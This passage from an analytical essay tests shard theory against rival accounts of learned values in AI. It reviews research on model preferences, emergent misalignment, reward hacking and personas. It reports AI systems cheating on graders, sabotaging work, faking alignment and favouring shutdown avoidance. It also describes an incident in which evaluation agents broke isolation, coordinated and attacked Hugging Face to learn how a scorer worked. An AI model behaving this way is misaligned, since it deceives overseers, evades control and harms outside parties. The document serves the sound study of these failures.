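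The survey is also a poor test of whether a model's preferences depend on context, because the context hardly changes. A model with dozens of separate influences on its choices would still answer consistently if the same ones were active every time.

Models' preferences look less consistent when researchers do change the context. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. A LessWrong reader reran some of these comparisons with a question that made clear that choosing one group meant not saving the other, and found much weaker preferences among nations and religions. Someone who had evidently worked on the paper replied that the new question describes different states of the world, so the scores need not match. That is reasonable, but it means the ten-to-one ratio describes answers to only one form of the question. *Alignment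 Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular situations, and reports that small changes to a prompt often reverse the choice.

Studies of patience also conflict. Mazeika and colleagues left out models that gave no consistent curve, and found that GPT-4o discounts future money along a smooth curve similar to the one that describes people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later, then looked more closely for the point at which each model switched. It concludes that they lack "stable, coherent preference functions" of the human kind.

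Two other studies bear on the question less directly, because they concern a model's guesses about what people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one and $20 for another, she should accept about $10 to swap the first for the second. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine models simulate preferences about flights, restaurants and products. Each model's answers were consistent, and the wording of the prompt mattered less than the choice of model. But the models agreed little with one another. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models' preferences converge, perhaps because their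 pretraining data overlap. Convergence would support the claim that a network's design has little effect on its values, and would count against heavy dependence on the path of training. Because the two results conflict, both points remain open.

The most useful experiment for shard theory tested whether a model's stated preferences influence its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the survey on seven models, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Half the prompts offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and half offered one from the bottom third. Three other language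 models compared the pieces in pairs without seeing the offers.

The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the preferences made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed an effect. The models could do better work, because pieces written under an instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work from a prompt with no sponsor.

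A shard theorist can say that the preferences were active while the model chose between A and B and inactive while it wrote an essay. But shard theorists had not named the preferences that would stay inactive, and the aversion to harm did carry over. Someone who thinks these models have consistent habits of answering survey questions but no preferences would have predicted the main result more firmly than a shard theorist. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance. Any account in which preferences depend on context would permit this pattern, and no one seems to have derived it from a model's reward history.

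### Narrow training, broad change

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* what their slides call "a coincidental discovery". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and does not mention the security holes. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AIs should enslave people, while the original model gave almost none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a security class.

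Other researchers whom the team surveyed before publication did not predict the result. Shard theory would probably have misled them, because it implies that a reinforced shard will activate again on similar inputs. A question about one's wishes for the world isn't much like a request for code, so the natural forecast in 2024 was that the bad behavior would stay within programming. A shard theorist could reply that the model was fine-tuned on examples, so the theory's claims about reward don't strictly apply. Or perhaps the similarity was in the decision to harm a user, which can come up in any conversation. This second reply may be right, but because "similar" is undefined, it could be given only after the result was known.

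Later work showed that the change is broad but uneven. Evans (2025), who worked on the study, said in a talk that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appears in models not trained on human preferences. He suspected that the training rewards malice in one domain and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Edward Turner (not Alex Turner) and colleagues (2026) found that a model learns to be misaligned in general more easily than on one subject. They have not tested whether their measures of ease can predict new cases.

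Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no convincing case where the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that pretraining settled much of the outcome, which is a small point against strong path dependence, though again the training was not reinforcement learning.

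Some follow-up results do look like contextual activation. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Evans, describes attempts to repair such models by mixing in good data, by corrective fine-tuning, or by adding prompts that gave an innocent reason for the bad behavior. The repaired models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests but often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training. One model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes generally behaved well, but it behaved badly whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food. This would have been a good risky prediction if a shard theorist had made it in 2024. But a shard theorist who explains this model by contextual activation also has to explain why the insecure-code model misbehaved in contexts that had nothing to do with code.

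*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews experiments that used reinforcement learning and so fall within shard theory's scope. At Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work on openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models cheated consistently, but the wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs.

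In Anthropic's experiments, the misalignment did not spread if the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. This fits Turner's account of reward, in which reward strengthens different computations when the model cheats with permission than when it cheats against instructions, even if both earn the same score. It is one of the better matches between the theory and a result from a large model, and a designer who treats reward as a measure of how good the outcome was would have no reason to expect it. However, no one seems to have published the prediction in advance, and a model that infers from its own behavior what sort of character it is playing would respond in the same way. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* uses this rival explanation to predict that the more blatantly the training examples break a norm, the more often the model will misbehave afterwards.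 If the training had merely damaged the model at random, the bad answers should not follow this pattern.

### Working for the grader

Turner gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents decide mainly by a close correlate of reward, and about a 60 per cent chance that they care about it at least somewhat. Laboratories now see behavior that bears on these forecasts. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training versions of several leading models reason about what the grader wants without any special prompting, citing published assessments of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and of its own GPT-5.6. OpenAI treats this reasoning as evidence that a model seeks reward, but as a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

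OpenAI's definition of a reward-seeker includes models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Turner's forecast was about valuing reward intrinsically, so a measurement that uses OpenAI's definition can't show whether the forecast was right.

When reports of models cheating on tests multiplied in 2025, Turner drafted a post conceding that part of his 2022 forecast had been wrong, but then changed his mind. His 2022 essay had asked whether agents come to pursue the reward signal itself. He decided that a model exploiting a faulty test is doing something different, which researchers call specification gaming, and he blamed the phrase "reward hacking" for the confusion. One LessWrong commenter replied to this line of argument that language models plainly do optimize reward, and that this is why they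 cheat. Turner is right that exploiting a faulty test differs from wanting reward. But an agent that wanted reward would also exploit faulty tests, so the cheating is compatible with both his forecast and its opposite.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that models pursue something like apparent success at the task, and that much of their behavior comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training". That description is close to Pope and Turner's shard theory. The same organization's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal. It also describes close relatives, such as an agent that cares about the return on a single action rather than on the whole task. These agents would behave like a reward-seeker in ordinary cases, so their behavior in those cases can't show which of them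 a developer has trained.

An incident in July 2026 produced much richer evidence. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, reports that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed, and they hoped to find a way to make cheating look legitimate.

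The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, with many agents in more than one group. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read a record of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

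On one reading, this is the reward-seeking that Turner thought unlikely. The agents spent days on what they believed a grader would accept, and used tactics that shards limited to previously rewarded behavior could not have devised. But some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists this "peer altruism" among the things she had not expected as an investigator. A few agents also held back for ethical reasons. Two agreed not to email a researcher for access because it would be social engineering, but they kept taking part in the attack.

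This mixture of motives fits shard theory better than the idea that an agent has a single goal. The evidence for altruism is weaker than it looks, though, because one agent agreed to sacrifice its run after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If those cases resembled the message board, shard theory would predict the cooperation. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. Before it began, METR had called for outside researchers to ask whether such behavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Shard theorists would need records of those runs to forecast an agent's motives from its rewards.

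### Reasoning that people can read

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* suggests that it is therefore time to re-examine Chan's nine theses, which people could only debate in the abstract in 2022.

One commenter expected language models to become maximizers and pursue reward as they reflected more. He replied that shard theory fits current models, which in his view do neither, but misleads about more reflective systems, and he called it "a better theory of animals than adult human motivations". He argued that a simple learner picks up whatever happens to accompany reward, but a smarter one may form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue it. Some people, he said, already come close to this when they set out to do whatever is fun or exciting. He therefore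 thought most of the conclusions about alignment that people had drawn from shard theory were wrong. He allowed that this change in models was not certain, and that delaying it might be a strategy for keeping AI safe.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident partly support his view. They reasoned explicitly and in detail about the scorer, as he expected more reflective systems to do. But this reasoning hadn't merged their other motives into one, at least during the few days that the investigators studied. His view would gain more support if, across a series of models, those that reasoned better had fewer separate motives.

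Chains of thought are also imperfect evidence. In the UK institute's experiments, penalizing a model for drifting too far from the original model led to written reasoning that did not match what the model was doing. When a model weighs its task against moral concerns in writing, the text resembles shards bidding for plans, but a single agent with one goal would write much the same thing if it were listing pros and cons.

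### One result, two claimants

Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks only. The model starts to write code that passes the automatic checks without solving the problem, and its reasoning mentions the grader. A shard theorist could cite the transcripts as evidence that reward has built an influence that favors passing checks and is active in coding, while an opponent could cite the same transcripts as evidence that the model wants a high score.

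Researchers had a similar argument in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*. A critic argued that Anthropic's Opus was obeying "an overpowering urge" rather than pursuing any goal such as pleasing a judge, because it hardly changed its behavior when the facts showed that the behavior wouldn't help. A researcher replied that he didn't know what would convince the critic that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and pointed to his team's experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

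That method gives a model different beliefs about what graders reward and checks whether its behavior follows. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that the researchers instilled the beliefs by further training on invented documents. One copy of the coding model might learn that graders prefer single quotation marks, and another that they prefer double. If the first copy then uses single marks in 60 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 30 points. Such a gap counts against the urge explanation, but the shard theorist and her opponent can both still say it fits their view.

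The two sides could not both claim the result if they had first predicted what the copies would do in a setting where the model was never rewarded, such as writing letters to a friend that the copies believe a grader will score.

| Account | Gap on coding tasks | Gap on graded letters | Gap on graded letters if the original training also rewarded letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wants a high score | At least 30 points | At least 30 | At least 30 |
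| Reward built a grader-pleasing shard in coding | At least 30 points | Under 5 | At least 30 |
| The model has an urge that ignores its beliefs | Under 5 points | Under 5 | Under 5 |

The developer should run the same test on the model before any reinforcement learning. One commenter suggested that models may learn from textbooks in their pretraining data that AI systems try to maximize reward. A large gap at that stage would be evidence for his suggestion and against both sides.

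The shard theorist also has to state before the test that a graded letter does not count as similar to a graded coding task. Otherwise, if the gap on letters turns out to be 30 points, she can say that the grader's presence was the relevant context and that the shard activated as the theory predicts.

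## Are rival accounts of learned values easier to test?

It is fair both to make shard theorists say beforehand which situations count as similar and to ask what people who prefer another account have committed themselves to.

Five questions are enough to assess each account. Does it define its central term clearly enough that two people applying it to the same system would agree? Does it state a mechanism? Does it make risky predictions? Did anyone write those predictions down before the results came in? How did its supporters respond to contrary evidence? Most of the rivals, like shard theory, are collections of separate claims, so an account can do well on one question and badly on another.

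### Selecting for reward

Chan, posting as LawrenceC, gave a modest version of the argument that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. He wrote that if you select agents hard enough to do well at X, you should end up with agents that care about things like X. For example, agents selected for human approval should seek approval even where people would object if they knew all the facts. He did not claim that agents would care about exactly X, and he thought reward hacking was quite likely but far from inevitable.

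Byrnes objected that developers do not want reward hacking and will try to choose a training method in which selection stops before producing it. He had avoided cocaine all his life because he knew it would addict him, and he thought an AI kept away from its reward signal for long enough might learn to avoid it in the same way. Chan called the point about developers a decent objection. Both agreed that reward hacking was possible but not inevitable, a claim that no observation could contradict.

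Turner disputed the argument itself. Someone hiring a dogsitter wants to know whether the sitter will steal when alone in the house, but can only turn away applicants who steal during the interview. That helps only if stealing during the interview predicts stealing when alone. Training likewise selects on what an agent does in training, so any claim about how the agent behaves elsewhere needs an extra premise.

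Another commenter replied that the premise often holds, because agents trained to score well at an Atari game still score well from a new starting position, and so probably go on roughly maximizing reward after training. Turner granted that a network trained to fetch a coin will collect more reward in new levels than an untrained one, but he thought this a weak, correlational claim. He expected to predict more by asking which stand-in for reward the network had learned. He also said that agents don't maximize reward even during training.

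Suppose a mouse gets 10 points for cheese and would get 1,000 for pressing a lever in a dead end it has never entered. A reward maximizer would press the lever, but the mouse doesn't. Someone defending the claim that the mouse maximizes reward could reply that it does so among the routes it has tried. Suppose the mouse also takes a longer route to the cheese than another it has tried, because it found the longer one first. The defender could then add that training favors habits that form early. With both additions, the account is little more than the claim that the mouse does what its training led it to do.

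Turner made this complaint to the commenter who had mentioned Atari. He said the claim that training selects for reward maximizers gains one condition after another, about the data the agent collected, what its network can easily represent, how it explores and how much skill the task allows. With these conditions added, the claim no longer predicts that agents will maximize reward in training.

The complaint is sound, but Turner similarly narrowed his own account when he later limited it to model-free methods. Conditions can also be useful if someone measures them. A researcher could show the mouse the lever in half of its training runs and predict the difference. Chan's version also led to a forecast, published in 2022, that reward-seeking would become more common as training tasks became more varied. Some recent models reason about their graders without prompting, which seems to support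 the forecast, but Chan gave no figure, and developers have since changed much else about training.

### An exact definition that fits too much

The expected-utility maximizer is the best-defined of the rivals. It gives every outcome o a utility U(o) and takes the action a with the highest average:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that any agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem does not describe how training would produce such an agent.

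The account is less exact about what counts as an outcome. Suppose a woman pays a little to swap a trip to Rome for one to Paris, pays again to swap Paris for London, and pays a third time to swap London for Rome. Her choices don't seem to fit any utility function. But a defender can say that Rome after giving up London is a different outcome from Rome at the start, and then a utility function does fit. To refute the account, a researcher has to settle the list of outcomes first. Mazeika's team did that with 500 outcomes, and the choices of larger models fit a utility function well, at least when the question was asked in that form.

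Most people who worry about such agents have a looser idea in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by anything like present methods will have alien preferences, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their argument does not depend on the AI being a strict maximizer. One LessWrong commenter, defending a similar claim, pointed out that an AI with a thousand goals as odd as maximizing the number of granite spheres would be just as dangerous. So an agent made of many shards would not refute their argument unless some of those shards led it to care about people.

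*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes much the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that critics make against shard theory. Barnett and colleagues run the company Mechanize, whose work will destroy the world, according to their critics. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems, without requiring them to produce a hostile superintelligence. In the chapter containing the book's main argument, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but effectively no research. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of evidence, including models that blackmail people, cheat on coding tasks or flatter users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings, and are therefore evidence of human drives rather than alien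 ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly behavior as evidence, because developers trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. answered that essay passage by passage. S.K.'s best example of an alien drive was GPT-4o, which developed an obsession with spirals and a persona that got users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also argued that no present model would gain anything by rebelling, because none can take over the world or manage without people. Barnett and colleagues thought the theory should predict that we would catch chatbots plotting to kill everyone, and S.K.'s argument explains why we haven't. It also means that good behavior from today's models can't count against the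 theory.

Other defenders questioned the demand for evidence. A reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument about the future doesn't fail just because data is lacking. The logic can be valid without data, but the argument depends on an empirical premise about what training does to an agent's motives.

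In an earlier LessWrong argument about the same charge, one commenter used the example of a dog in a burning house. People who say the fire will kill the dog make falsifiable predictions against anyone who expects the fire to die down, but not against someone who expects it to grow and somehow spare the dog. On this view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories, and if their forecasts can't be told apart, both have the same problem. Another commenter objected that a theory that the sky may be green or not green is unfalsifiable whatever anyone else believes. Both are right, because the first was talking about risky predictions and the second about Popper's test.

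Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and then said their views had always been compatible with both. One Forum reader denied them credit even for predicting that AI systems would exploit flawed rewards, a problem researchers had known about for years. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

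Barnett and colleagues hold an opposing view that is not much more precise. They write that you do get what you train for, just as a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will come to condemn it. S.K. offered extramarital sex as a counterexample. Barnett and colleagues also expected the most plausible risks to be ones with precedents, such as reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later grew out of an attempt to cheat a scorer. Barnett and colleagues could say they expected that kind of cause, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say they had warned about the attack's scale.

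### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a random goal from the set of goals compatible with its training. This assumption builds on a formalism from Turner's earlier papers about power-seeking. By 2023 he regretted spending thousands of hours on those papers, sometimes imagined retracting them, and had cited the maze network as evidence against the assumption.

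He argued that training leaves open what a compatible goal rewards once the cheese is outside the top-right region, and that most such goals favor something unrelated to cheese or the corner. How improbable this makes the actual result depends on how one samples the goals. Suppose that each new maze has 100 open squares, 15 of them in the top-right region, and that the cheese lies outside that region (invented numbers, but close to the real mazes). If the square a random goal rewards most is drawn separately in each maze, the goal has a 16 per cent chance of sending the mouse to the corner region or the cheese in any one maze. The chance that it does so in all of ten mazes is 0.16¹⁰, about one in 90 million.

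Turner's own hypothesis was that the network would develop motivations tied to the obvious things that had accompanied reward. He based his forecast about the top-right region on this hypothesis, and says he registered the forecast before seeing how the network behaved in new mazes. If we take him to mean a 90 per cent chance of the corner or the cheese in each maze, the probability that all ten come out right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then favor Turner's by about 30 million to one.

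He argued from this result that the assumption about random goals is improbable, which removes much of the support for Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown. He still thought it reasonably likely that AI systems will seek power.

The argument is good, but the figure of 30 million depends heavily on Turner's assumption that an unconstrained goal would vary randomly from maze to maze. If a random goal instead rewards the same position in every maze, 15 goals in 100 send the mouse to the corner region all ten times, and Turner's lead shrinks to little more than two to one. Someone who thinks that networks tend to learn simple goals could also keep the training-compatible set and give much more weight to "go to the top right".

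One commenter replied to Turner that the maze result was no evidence against the assumption, because several factors may sway the mouse and it may still be acting optimally for some reward function that also fits its behavior in training. Turner agreed that such a function exists, but said that anyone can nearly always find one after the fact, and that the useful question is how strongly a hypothesis predicted the result compared with its rivals. Similarly, if a weather forecaster gives a one per cent chance of snow and it snows, the forecast isn't contradicted, but we have reason to trust the forecaster less.

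The reply does have force against a stronger claim Turner made, that the network does not internally represent a reward function and optimize it, because the mouse's movements can't settle whether it does. Turner conceded that what his team found inside the network was only in some tension with the idea that it does, and he offered to bet on what further work would show.

Krakovna was defending only her forecast about power. She added that Turner's "motivations" looked like training-compatible goals in a broader sense, and that she would expect a system with them to seek power, because power goes along with many kinds of reward. She planned to reword the assumption so that a goal could be an implicit representation of desired features. The new wording would have been more accurate, but it would also count the cheese circuits in the maze network as a goal, so that example could no longer be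 evidence against her account.

Krakovna's forecast that, with nine suitable states, at least 90 per cent of agents should avoid shutdown is still the most definite that any of these accounts offers. A researcher could train 100 small agents, then add an off switch and count how many avoid shutdown. If only 40 did, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. The forecast may not carry over to commercial systems, though. Krakovna said it was not meant for language models. Turner at first saw nothing in the formal assumptions to exclude them, but later accepted that their fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which the proof leaves out.

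### Steering, bidding and deadlock in people

Byrnes's account of the brain overlaps so much with shard theory that few observations could distinguish them. In a reply to LawrenceC, he divided disgust into three parts. One is inborn, one belongs to the learned model of the world, and the third is a learned output that develops over a lifetime and feeds into a hardwired system in the brainstem. That system also has its own access to tastes and smells.

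On Byrnes's account, a person who lost the learned parts should still recoil from a bitter taste but no longer from the thought of eating a rat. Jacob Steiner's work in the 1970s supports the first prediction: he found that babies born without a working cortex grimace at bitter liquids. But that was long before Byrnes wrote, and a shard theorist, who also allows a few inborn reactions, would have expected it too. The accounts differ on how much is inborn. Byrnes left open how much of deference to authority is inborn, which is candid but gives researchers nothing to check.

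In Sotala's account, subagents make bids, and a mechanism chooses among them based partly on reinforcement and partly on which subagents have made successful predictions. For example, if anger often causes harm, reward might strengthen a rule that blocks anger by producing confusion. Over time, the person seems to contain a confused part that wants to keep the anger out. One could explain almost any feeling this way, and Sotala did not say how to tell when such an explanation is wrong.

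Sotala's claim about successful predictions is more promising, because Pope and Turner say nothing like it. If Sotala is right, a part of the mind that keeps predicting correctly should gain influence even when following it brings no extra reward, which should not happen if only reinforcement counts. Researchers could test this with a task in which some cues predict well and others bring more reward, though Sotala did not propose one.

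Minsky gave a rule for what happens when parts of a mind disagree, and shard theory doesn't. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the longer two subordinate agents stay in conflict, the weaker their common superior becomes against its own competitors, until something else takes over. Suppose a child is halfway between a juice box and a friendly adult, and the juice has a slightly stronger pull. A winner-takes-all rule predicts that she will go to the juice. Minsky's rule predicts that if the two pulls are nearly equal and she dithers, she will wander off and do something else, and that this will happen more often the closer the pulls are. Repeated observation could show that this is false, but Minsky didn't say how long a conflict has to last, so one child who dithers for a minute without wandering off wouldn't refute the rule.

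"Subagent" is no better defined than "shard". Sotala increasingly used "parts" and "subsystems" as his series went on, because "agent" suggested more rationality than he meant.

### Assistants as characters

The newest rival account holds that a language model works somewhat like an author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this idea, which it credits to earlier writers, and presents Anthropic's evidence for it. While a model learns to predict text, it learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and machines. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. The account predicts that a training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

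Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model starts out 99 per cent sure that the Assistant is an honest helper and 1 per cent sure that it is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious coder adds an unrequested security hole half the time, while an honest one does so by accident 1 per cent of the time. After one example of insecure code, the odds of malice to honesty are 0.01 × 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.01, so the probability of malice is 34 per cent. After two examples it is 96 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a security class, both characters would have written it, and the odds would not have changed. This is how the account explains why Betley's team saw misalignment spread when the insecure code was unrequested but not when it was requested for a class.

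The arithmetic is wrong if taken literally, because Betley's model still answered most questions normally after thousands of such examples. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't support the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about who is speaking.

The account makes predictions that shard theory would not. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to say that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Someone who expects training to affect behavior in similar situations would look for changes in answers about birds. A shard theorist can reply that the model was fine-tuned on examples rather than rewarded. Repeating the experiment with rewards for archaic names would address that objection.

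Marks and colleagues cite other evidence from Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems to a model's pretraining data. Descriptions of badly behaved systems led to a worse-behaved assistant after post-training, and descriptions of well-behaved ones led to a better-behaved assistant. The experiment could easily have found no difference if post-training had overridden the effect of the added text.

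Researchers can also measure part of what the account describes. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far each is operating as its usual Assistant. Movement away from the Assistant along this direction predicts when a model will slip into harmful or bizarre behavior. Two people with the same model could find the same direction, which nobody could do with a shard in 2022. Researchers still need other measurements to tell which character a model has moved towards.

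Marks and colleagues say it would count against their account if an assistant behaved in ways extremely different from any person, fictional character or other persona. They discuss three awkward cases. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 is 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute all three to the model's limits as an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. We would stop reading the line as the character speaking only if the number were a code for readers.

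This explanation attributes the failure to an auxiliary assumption, which can sometimes be checked. If a model miscounts the letters in a word both as the Assistant and when it continues the text of a schoolbook, the underlying model can't count them. If it gets the schoolbook right, Marks and colleagues, who do not propose this check, need another explanation.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's side of a conversation in which the user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task that the model likes, and tails meant one that it dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while the version before post-training was typically close to even. This seems to count against the account, since the Assistant wasn't speaking, but the result has several possible explanations. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other text, the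 model may have learned to tell stories that turn out in the Assistant's favour, or the model may have preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that observations like this do little to distinguish these explanations.

The persona account also allows that a model might switch between characters. If developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could play a character who lies, or it could switch on those questions to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. A model that changes character with the topic resembles the collection of contextually activated influences that shard theory describes. If the persona account allows enough switching, its disagreement with shard theory becomes partly about wording.

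Marks and colleagues published their account a year after Betley's team reported the surprising finding that training a model on insecure code could lead it to talk of enslaving people. Others had described language models as simulators of characters since 2022, but no one seems to have used the idea to predict that result. Yudkowsky and Soares's book may offer the most useful rival account, because the alien drives it describes should produce behavior that no character would show. The spirals could be a first test if both sides agreed beforehand whether a mystical machine from science fiction counts as a character.

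### The accounts against the five tests

| Account | Central term defined? | Mechanism stated? | Risky predictions? | Registered before results? | When evidence went against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward maximizer** | Partly. "Reward" can mean a stored number, a grader's verdict or approval. | Yes. Training strengthens whatever scores well among the things the agent tried. | Some. Reward-seeking should grow as tasks become more varied. | Once. Chan published that forecast in 2022, without a figure. | Defenders added conditions until, for Turner, the prediction was gone. |
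| **Expected-utility maximizer** | Yes for the formula, no for what counts as an outcome. | No. The theorem covers consistent choices and leaves out how training produces them. | Few about present systems. Consistency over a fixed list of outcomes is one. | Hardly. A commenter offered a bet on a stronger maze agent, and no one seems to have run it. | Critics complain that every result turns out to have been compatible with it. |
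| **Training-compatible goals** | Yes. A reward function either fits the training behavior or doesn't. | No. It assumes that the agent learns one at random. | Yes. With nine suitable states, at least 90 per cent of agents avoid shutdown. | The number follows from a proof, but the dispute produced no test of it. | Krakovna conceded that it predicts little else, then planned a looser definition of a goal. |
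| **Byrnes's learning and steering** | Fairly well. He assigns functions to parts of the brain. | Yes. Inborn reactions combine with learned ones. | Few about values, because he leaves open which social reactions are inborn. | No. He explained rising heritability after seeing the figures. | He admits gaps readily, which leaves little to refute. |
| **Subagents (Sotala, Minsky)** | No. Sotala himself moved to "parts" and "subsystems". | Partly. Sotala has a selection mechanism and Minsky a rule for deadlock. | Two possible ones, about accurate forecasters and about deadlock, both without numbers. | No one seems to have done so. | Sotala gave up the word and kept the model. |
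| **Personas** | Partly. Researchers can measure distance from the Assistant, but almost any character can count. | Yes. Training favors characters who would have given the trained answer. | Yes. Narrow training should bring a character's other traits with it. | Mostly no. The main statement came after the surprising results. | Marks and colleagues list awkward cases and blame the model's limits, without a check. |
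| **Shard theory** | Loosely in 2022. Turner's 2024 version allows a negative result. | For learning, yes. For combining bids, no. | A few, mainly about the maze network. | Yes, but the team has not published most of its own forecasts. | The team blamed its regression for one miss, and Turner narrowed his claim about reward. |
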